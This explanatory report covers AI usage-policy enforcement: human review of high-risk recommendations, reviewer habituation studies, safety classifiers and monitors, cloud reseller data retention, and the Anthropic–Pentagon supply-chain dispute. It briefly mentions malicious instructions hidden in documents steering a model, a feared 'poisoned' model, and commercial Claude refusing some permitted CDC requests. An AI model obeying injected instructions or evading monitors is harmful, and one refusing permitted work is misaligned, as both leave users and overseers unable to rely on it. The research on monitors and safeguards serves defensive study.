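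Resale makes it even harder to identify the person behind a request. A reseller opens or steals accounts and sells access to people who can't or don't want to register themselves, as the group that Microsoft sued in 2024 allegedly did. The provider sees one account sending requests from many people on unrelated subjects, as it would with a legitimate public chatbot. If the provider bans the account, the buyers lose the access they paid for, including those who used it for harmless purposes such as homework, and the reseller can move buyers to another account.

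## Limits that the customer has to enforce

Some rules in a usage policy govern what people do with a model's answer after they receive it. If a company has Claude rank job applicants, Anthropic's systems can detect the ranking, but not whether a recruiter then reads the applications or rejects everyone in the bottom half. The contract, including any flow-down terms, gives the company a reason to follow these rules, but only the company can carry them out.

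### What Anthropic requires of its customers

Customers have to enforce most of Anthropic's high-risk requirements themselves. In 2025 Anthropic applied them only to consumer-facing uses. Since November 2026, they have covered anyone who uses Claude to produce a recommendation about an individual in one of the 11 listed areas.

A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it or gives it to someone who might rely on it. Anthropic requires this person to have enough training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence if the law demands one for the work, and the authority to change the result. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. An accountant who has Claude prepare a client's tax return therefore has to check the return and answer for its mistakes. The client must have access to a clear notice that AI was involved, though the notice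 doesn't have to name the model.

Decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full or granting a public benefit, need no reviewer. Paying only half the claim still requires review. The distinction makes sense because a wrongly paid claim costs the insurer money, while a wrongly refused one may leave a patient without treatment.

The review rule is hard to enforce partly because Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully" or set a minimum time, so a firm that spends ten seconds on each case could claim to comply.

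### Machinery

The conditions Anthropic added in 2026 for physical equipment are easier to check. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone, for example by driving through a space where people may be present or by giving a patient a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Without that rule, Anthropic could endanger people by suspending the account of a customer whose machines were running.

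Limits on speed, force, temperature and the like must work independently of the model. Suppose a factory has Claude direct a robot arm that should never move faster than 25 centimetres a second near workers. Writing the limit into Claude's prompt isn't enough, because the model may make a mistake or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document it reads. A separate controller can cap the speed whatever command Claude sends, and an inspector can test it by sending a command that exceeds the cap.

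These conditions don't apply if a qualified person checks the arm's planned movements before it makes them. The factory then depends on that person's attention instead of on the controller.

### A procedure for companies that build on a model

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends measures for companies whose products run on Claude. They are suggestions, but a company that breaks the policy can lose its access. With a few additions, they make a workable procedure:

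1. List everything the product will do and compare each use with the provider's policy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises public-sector customers to do this before they build anything, because some restrictions are absolute while others allow exceptions.
2. Make users sign up, and give each one an identifier. The company can attach it to requests so that Anthropic can trace a violation to one user. Anthropic asks companies to *hash* these identifiers, which means converting them into strings that are impractical to reverse. A plain hash of an email address is weak, since anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A random internal number, hashed with a secret key, is safer.
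3. Restrict what users can enter. A product can offer a fixed set of prompts, or answer only from documents that the company has chosen.
4. Add a classifier for the product's own rules. Anthropic offers a free real-time filter, and a company can also have Claude or a moderation service check prompts.
5. Record an identifier for each call to the model, so that staff can find the exact exchange later. The company should also limit who can read these logs and how long it keeps them.
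6. Have people review flagged prompts, then warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules.
7. Keep evidence of all this, including the version of the policy in force, test results, the reviewers' names and the decisions they changed.

The identifiers can protect both users' privacy and the company. If Anthropic knows that one user out of 10,000 is responsible for every violation, it has less reason to suspend the whole company's access. Restricting inputs prevents more misuse than the other measures but also removes much of a general chatbot's value, so it suits products with a narrow purpose.

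### Screening job applicants

In surveys of US human resources professionals, the share of organisations using AI for such work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, according to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). Hiring is the most common use. Suppose a firm wants Claude to help at every stage of filling its vacancies. Anthropic's policy treats the stages differently:

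| Step | Do the high-risk requirements apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the job advert | No | It doesn't concern a particular person |
| Answering general questions with a chatbot | No, but the chatbot must disclose that it is AI | It neither advises nor decides about an applicant |
| Removing applicants who lack a required licence | No, if the firm uses a fixed rule | The model exercises no judgement |
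| Summarising applications for a recruiter | No, unless the summary recommends an outcome | The policy exempts internal summaries |
| Scoring or ranking applicants | Yes | The policy lists screening and ranking |
| Inviting the top 50 to an interview | Yes | The exception for favourable decisions doesn't cover hiring |
| Sending rejections that a recruiter has decided on | No further review | A person has already made the decision |

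The exemption for summaries leaves a gap. If Claude omits an applicant's most relevant job from a summary, the recruiter may reject the applicant even though Claude made no recommendation.

To review a ranking properly, the recruiter needs the original applications, knowledge of the job and the power to move anyone up or down. A recruiter who can only click "confirm", or who needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking, lacks the authority Anthropic requires. The recruiter also needs enough time. If 2,000 applications arrive in a week and one recruiter spends 40 hours on them, each gets 72 seconds. Spending three minutes on each would take 100 hours. A firm that bought the model to avoid reading applications may save much less than it expected.

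Some systems give the reviewer little to check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%, using a component trained on 1,000 earlier applicants. A recruiter who sees only "62%" can't tell whether the system has underrated someone, so a meaningful review would involve watching the interview or reading the transcript. If the system also inferred emotions such as enthusiasm from the applicant's face, review would not make it acceptable, because Anthropic bans emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons.

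The firm may be tempted to hide the notice about AI in small print, because about two-thirds of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Anthropic's high-risk requirements don't include an appeal or a bias audit, but local law may add duties. New York City, for example, requires bias audits and notice to candidates for the hiring tools its law covers.

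### How review turns into routine approval

Reviewers with full authority may still follow the model. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose among job candidates with advice from a racially biased AI. They picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. Better advice can also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a higher-quality AI.

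Programmers who review AI-written code provide some of the best evidence of how review changes over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code for open-source projects. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months in 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths:

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
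|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The decline in comments came mostly from reviewers who had begun approving more often. Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before. This suggests that many reviewers were inspecting the code less closely. But 28% of reviewers approved less often, and even at the end most reviews didn't result in approval.

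Better AI agents could also explain the rise in approval. Yu and colleagues found that the proposed changes were no smaller later in the period, and that approval rose more consistently with a reviewer's experience than with the date. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. That rules out a general rise in leniency, but it also fits with an improvement in the AI's code alone. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so their results suggest but do not prove that scrutiny declined.

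*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that reviewers' behaviour changed, but did not find the expected deterioration in the language of their comments. The approval rate changed steadily rather than suddenly. A firm that waits for careless comments or a sudden change may therefore miss the decline.

Mistakes could be harder to learn from in hiring than in programming. Bad code may eventually crash, but a recruiter rarely finds out that a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

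*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. The firm has to measure the time a reviewer spends on a case separately from the delay before the review. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median delay rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code was waiting in a queue.

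A falling rate of disagreement between reviewers and the model is another warning sign, but a firm shouldn't set a target for disagreement. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test tended to get worse employees. The paper recommends an experiment that compares people working alone with people who see the AI's prediction, with and without the evidence behind it. The firm should also check whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants than for others.

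Several inexpensive measures could help keep reviewers attentive. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Recruiters can also regularly judge applications without AI to maintain their skills. A firm could also slip in a few deliberately misranked applications to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Enforcing a company's own policy on a hosted model

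A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines also has to do the provider's share of enforcement. It can start with an off-the-shelf classifier, but that classifier applies the rules its developer chose.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a way to correct the classifier without retraining it. The company first has people or a language model label examples according to its written policy. It then trains two probes on the classifier's internal activations. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict has missed a violation, and the other the chance that an "unsafe" verdict has blocked something harmless. If a verdict is more likely to be wrong than right, the system reverses it.

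The researchers tested three classifiers on two collections of conversations. Adding the probes raised agreement with the policy in all six combinations of classifier and collection. The largest gain was for the Beaver classifier, from 78.7% to 92.0% on one collection. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the violations that the classifiers had missed. In three combinations they also blocked more harmless exchanges, and Beaver's rate of such errors on the same collection rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. For all these figures, the researchers took GPT-5-Nano's interpretation of the policy as correct. Agreement with human labels improved in only four of the six combinations.

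The method can also add a rule. The researchers prohibited the model from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contained nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had never learned this rule. On one collection, the probes brought these classifiers' detection of such violations to within 1.8 percentage points of their detection of violations of rules they had learned.

The same estimates can show a company that its traffic has changed. Sandoval and Topcu gradually added a type of harm that the probes had not encountered in training, and their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. But the alarm typically came only after the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic, and there were false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without any new material. The monitor could detect a large number of new attacks, but probably not one careful attacker among 100,000 users. After an alarm, the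 company has to label fresh examples, typically 600, and retrain the probes. This was enough in 79 of 100 simulated cases, and in the others the classifier itself would have needed further training.

The company also has to apply each verdict to the right request before the user sees the answer. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this. It keeps the evidence from each request separate, runs the checks that the company's policy specifies, and holds the answer until they finish. If a required check does not run, the user gets a fixed refusal. When the researchers removed the mechanisms that separate requests, the software released answers to 878 harmful test requests that it would otherwise have refused.

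On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a policy based on probes reduced successful attacks in the HarmBench test from 39.4% to 3.3%, but raised refusals of harmless requests in another test from 0.8% to 3.1%. The software kept at least 96% of the normal output speed. The estimated remaining risk depends on which judge is used. HarmBench's own classifier rated 8.4% of the answers harmful, down from 50.1% without the policy. The policy checked each answer only once, after 64 tokens. Checking after every token covers the whole answer but raised refusals of harmless requests to 5.2%.

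Companies can use the software for rules that a model's safety training doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules against supplying the text of books and songs, and these rules stopped 94% to 97% of requests for it. One of the book rules also increased refusals of harmless requests by seven percentage points, so a company that doesn't need it is better off without it.

The two methods complement each other because one improves the verdict and the other ensures that it takes effect. A company that reaches Claude through the API could still use Sandoval and Topcu's method on a classifier it hosts itself, but Zhang and colleagues' software needs access to the model's own activations. Both papers tested only single exchanges, and neither tested attackers who adapt to the probes.

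### What cloud resellers check

A company that buys a model through a cloud reseller divides enforcement with two other businesses. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models from several developers, changed this division twice in 2026. The April edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system. When Fable 5 arrived in June, customers had to let AWS send their data to Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports. The November edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives the task of storing and reviewing the data to AWS:

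| | April, all models | June, Fable 5 | November, Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored for abuse detection | Nothing | All prompts and outputs, for 30 days | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days |
| Who stores it | Nobody | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who may read it | Nobody | Anthropic's reviewers | AWS reviewers, if a classifier flags it |
| What the model's developer may receive | Anonymised classifier statistics | The prompts and outputs | None of the stored prompts or outputs |

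The June arrangement angered customers who had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with AWS. The November terms address that objection, but Anthropic now depends on AWS to notice when these customers break its policy.

For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's system in which customers hold the monitoring data, have zero data retention until 31 December 2026.

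Customers still have to configure storage correctly. AWS's *Data retention* explains that the storage setting applies to one geographical region at a time, and that a region without a setting follows each model's default. A bank that has turned storage off in one region could still have its data stored in another.

AWS holds customers responsible for what their end users enter. If it detects a possible violation, it may email the address on the account to ask how the customer is using the service. It can suspend a customer who doesn't reply, so a firm whose account still lists a former employee's address could miss the email and lose its hiring system.

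Microsoft's systems and staff look for patterns of abuse in prompts and outputs on its Foundry platform, and some customers can apply to change this monitoring. In 2025 Microsoft warned that detection might be less accurate without human review. Except in severe or recurring cases, Microsoft usually gave customers a chance to explain or fix the problem and prevent it from happening again before suspending them.

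A large cloud company may not have tested every model it offers. Microsoft evaluates the models that Azure sells directly, but not Anthropic's models or the open models that Azure offers from other sources. Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety evaluations whether or not it has evaluated the model.

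## When a government customer rejects the limits

A military customer may run a model on classified networks where the provider can see very little, and may object to a private company setting any rules for it. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since reviewed that decision and reached opposite results.

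### The Pentagon's version of the policy

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic had agreed different restrictions with some government customers, including the Pentagon. By January 2026, the companies that gave the Pentagon access to Claude had accepted a shorter list of prohibitions. The list allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autonomous warfare, a model could select a target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the strike by itself.

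Anthropic had almost no way to enforce either prohibition. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores or the prompts, and the monitor couldn't interrupt the model. Claude might decline a request because of its training, but otherwise Anthropic had only the Pentagon's agreement to follow the policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit".

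A government customer without such an arrangement gets the ordinary safeguards. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly as a reason to distrust the company.

### From the contract to the ultimatum

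In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting, and the two prohibitions had been in place throughout.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". This kind of term, also worded as "all lawful purposes" or "any lawful use", lets the customer use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

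Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for it and that a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a department-wide rule.

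Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody has identified any step the company took to stop it.

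Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and too important for it to give up. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

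### What the government did

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

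Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two separate laws. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic stood to lose far more than a $200 million contract. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

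Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the two laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under the other go to a federal trial court.

### The California ruling

The trial judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

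The designation before Lin relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect national security systems from the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Lin read this as a law about covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them over months of polite emails, so in her view the company didn't fit the definition.

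She also examined whether Anthropic could change a model that the military was already using. Michael had warned, in his memorandum supporting the designation, that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that once it has delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down that copy, and that the copy doesn't change on its own. To update a model, Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each replacement before approving it.

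The government didn't rebut this evidence but changed its argument, saying the real danger was a future version of Claude that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people can't fully inspect.

The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that it had lost this trust mainly because the company criticised it in public. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. She therefore found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. The government's other dealings with Anthropic also undermined its claim to fear sabotage.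 In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model.

Lin also found procedural failures. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the measures took effect. The law also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which less intrusive measures it considered, but Hegseth's letters to congressional committees didn't mention any. The government admitted that no law authorised the ban on contractors' unrelated business.

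Lin objected to the penalties that went beyond choosing another vendor. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit reviewed the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

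In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other harms. Anthropic argued that Congress was concerned with hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority read the words more broadly. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under these definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks does both, whatever its motives.

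Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that they were irrelevant. He relied on the company's account of training Claude to follow its principles and on occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

The majority disagreed with Lin about Anthropic's power to alter a model in use. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour with each new version it trains, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that both majority judges raised the unpredictability of AI models at the hearing in May, where Rao called Claude "a fundamental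 black box".

Each court is partly right about this. Anthropic can't make a frozen copy of Claude turn against its user halfway through a mission. But the same copy might refuse an unusual order that nobody tried in testing, and the next version might refuse different ones. Testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The Pentagon would face the same problem with any model it bought to replace Claude.

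The majority also rejected Anthropic's procedural claims. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon delay notice in urgent cases. The majority held that even if the Pentagon was wrong to do so here, the error was harmless, because Anthropic later received the supporting documents, responded to them and lost. The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of using less intrusive measures, such as examining every contractor's use of Claude.

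### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She argued that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. On that reading, the word does not apply to an honest supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract.

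She also said that whoever replaces Anthropic will know that the Pentagon can respond to a disagreement over terms by declaring the company a national security threat. She argued that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product.

The best textual evidence for the majority's reading is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, even though the 2010 law already used the narrower "an adversary". The best evidence for Henderson's is the word "maliciously". If "manipulate" covers every deliberate choice about how a product works, Congress had little reason to specify that introducing an unwanted function must be malicious. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the record of Congress's deliberations contradicts the majority's dictionary-based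 reading.

Her reading also fits commercial practice better. Almost every AI provider restricts what its models do, so the majority's definition makes almost every provider a potential supply-chain risk. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a company is necessary for national security, but the majority's deference suggests that courts will rarely question that finding.

### Why both rulings can stand

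The two courts interpreted different laws:

| | Designation in the California case | Designation in the D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered, besides sabotage and malicious functions | Otherwise subverting a system | Extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
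| What it protects | National security systems | A wider class of information technology |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

A company can meet the second definition without being an adversary. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority in Washington therefore said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

Under the rulings, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's information systems, even when a contractor would supply Claude as part of a larger product. But the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic has no legal force, and Lin's ruling also blocks agencies from carrying out the president's order.

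The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and asked whether it had caused the government's actions. The majority in Washington found no causal link, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes its reasoning at length. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the contract term.

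Lin used the same timeline to reach the opposite conclusion. The restrictions had existed for two years without any security complaint, and Hegseth raised the idea of a designation only after the dispute had reached the press. The announcement came a day after Amodei's public statement, which both gave the final refusal of the term and criticized the Pentagon, so the timing doesn't establish which one provoked the response.

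The legal tests also differed slightly. In California, Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. The courts were also reviewing different measures. The refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't explain well why the Pentagon would forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting.

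Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, the government appealed against Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. When Lin issued her final ruling in August, Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

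### What OpenAI agreed to

On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reached an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work. It published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added more on 2 March. OpenAI claims to have kept three "red lines" against using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two closely match the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop.

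The agreement opens by allowing the Pentagon to use the AI for "all lawful purposes", the term it had demanded from Anthropic. Use must be consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The Pentagon largely determines its own operational requirements, so that phrase adds little protection.

**Autonomous weapons.** The Pentagon may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". The clause therefore requires human control of a weapon only if another rule already does. It also cites a January 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems. Testing helps with Amodei's worry about reliability, but the Pentagon judges whether a system has passed.

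The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same structure. It forbids the system from taking over decisions that existing rules require a human to approve, and it doesn't require human approval for any others.

The original text on surveillance requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it arguably permits monitoring under even a weak constraint.

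The added language on surveillance, in place after 2 March, is considerably stronger. It forbids intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and specifies that this includes tracking people with personal data bought from companies. A government agency that wants to know where someone sleeps could buy location records collected by phone apps instead of getting a warrant. A rule that mentions such purchases doesn't depend on whether the law restricts them yet.

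The added clauses cover only surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate", while Amodei was concerned that a model might collect more than its user intended. If an analyst asks for everything about a foreign suspect and the model assembles profiles of 40 Americans who had phoned him, the Pentagon could argue that nobody deliberately monitored them. The new language also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could try to read as permitting whatever those laws permit.

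OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, won't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The clauses OpenAI has quoted don't include this.

OpenAI runs the models only in data centres and doesn't supply them for *edge devices* (computers in the field, such as one on board a drone). OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. But when the link is working, a model in a distant data centre could in principle choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon.

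OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, including classifiers that it runs and updates. It also says it won't provide models without safety training. Anthropic had no comparable control over Claude Gov.

OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The published text doesn't specify how many of these staff there will be, what they may see or whether they can stop anything. Being in the loop could mean reviewing a sample of flagged prompts each week, or it could mean having to approve each new use, which would be a much stronger role.

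OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, as with any contract. But it would first have to learn of the breach, and by then the military might depend on the model. A supplier that threatened to leave during a war would also give the Pentagon the same reason for alarm it cited against Anthropic.

### Law, contract and architecture

OpenAI's protections rest on different foundations, and different people can remove them:

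| Limit | What it rests on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search and surveillance laws | Law | Congress changes them, or officials interpret them narrowly |
| Human control of some weapons and decisions | Law and Pentagon policy, repeated in the contract | The Pentagon revises its policy |
| No deliberate surveillance with bought data | Contract | The Pentagon reads "deliberate" narrowly, or OpenAI never learns of a breach |
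| No models on edge devices | Architecture | OpenAI agrees to supply them |
| Classifiers | Architecture, plus the contractual right to run them | They miss a violation, or the Pentagon insists on looser settings |
| Cleared staff | People, plus the Pentagon's willingness to give them access | They see too little or lack authority |

A limit that rests only on law places no new restrictions on the Pentagon, though it lets OpenAI end the contract if the Pentagon violates it. OpenAI argues that its agreement does more because the agreement refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for the 2023 directive, but not for "applicable law" or "Department policy". A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue that these phrases mean the law and policy in force when someone uses the system.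 Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question.

OpenAI also claims that its architecture lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. This is more true of some lines than others. OpenAI can easily check where its models run, because it operates them. It can probably also detect some flagrant violations, such as a request to rank every resident of Chicago by political loyalty.

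Most of the other limits depend on facts that don't appear in a prompt. If an analyst uploads a file of phone locations and asks which devices visited a certain address, a classifier may identify the task as tracking. But the text doesn't show whether the phones belong to Americans, whether the Pentagon bought the data or whether a court approved the search. It also doesn't show whether an officer properly reviewed a strike that the model recommended. The ranking of job applicants raises the same problem, but the missing facts about a strike may also be classified.

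Cleared staff could fill some of these gaps if they can ask what an operation is for and inspect records outside the model. OpenAI hasn't published anything that gives them the right to do either. It also hasn't published test results showing how often its classifiers catch military misuse, and secrecy would make any such results difficult for outsiders to check. It would be more accurate to say that the staff and classifiers can detect some violations than that they can "verify" compliance.

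OpenAI is nevertheless right that its design gives it more control than Anthropic had. It criticises other laboratories for reducing their technical safeguards in national security work and relying mainly on usage policies, and the court record shows that this describes Claude Gov fairly well. In a leaked internal memorandum, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". But Anthropic couldn't monitor its own limits at all, so they depended even more on the Pentagon's good faith.

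The comparison is a problem for the government's legal argument. The Pentagon said it feared a supplier that could interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic couldn't block any prompts to Claude Gov, while OpenAI can update a classifier overnight and block thousands. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, OpenAI seems to have at least as much power as Anthropic to "manipulate" a product and "deny" its function. OpenAI is safe from a designation mainly because the Pentagon has accepted its terms, and a later secretary could change that policy.

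### Terms for other suppliers

Hegseth's January instruction applies to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, including Anthropic's rivals. He told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon also plans a working group with the leading laboratories and cloud companies. Suppliers could use it to negotiate common limits, since a supplier that holds out alone can expect to lose the work to a competitor.

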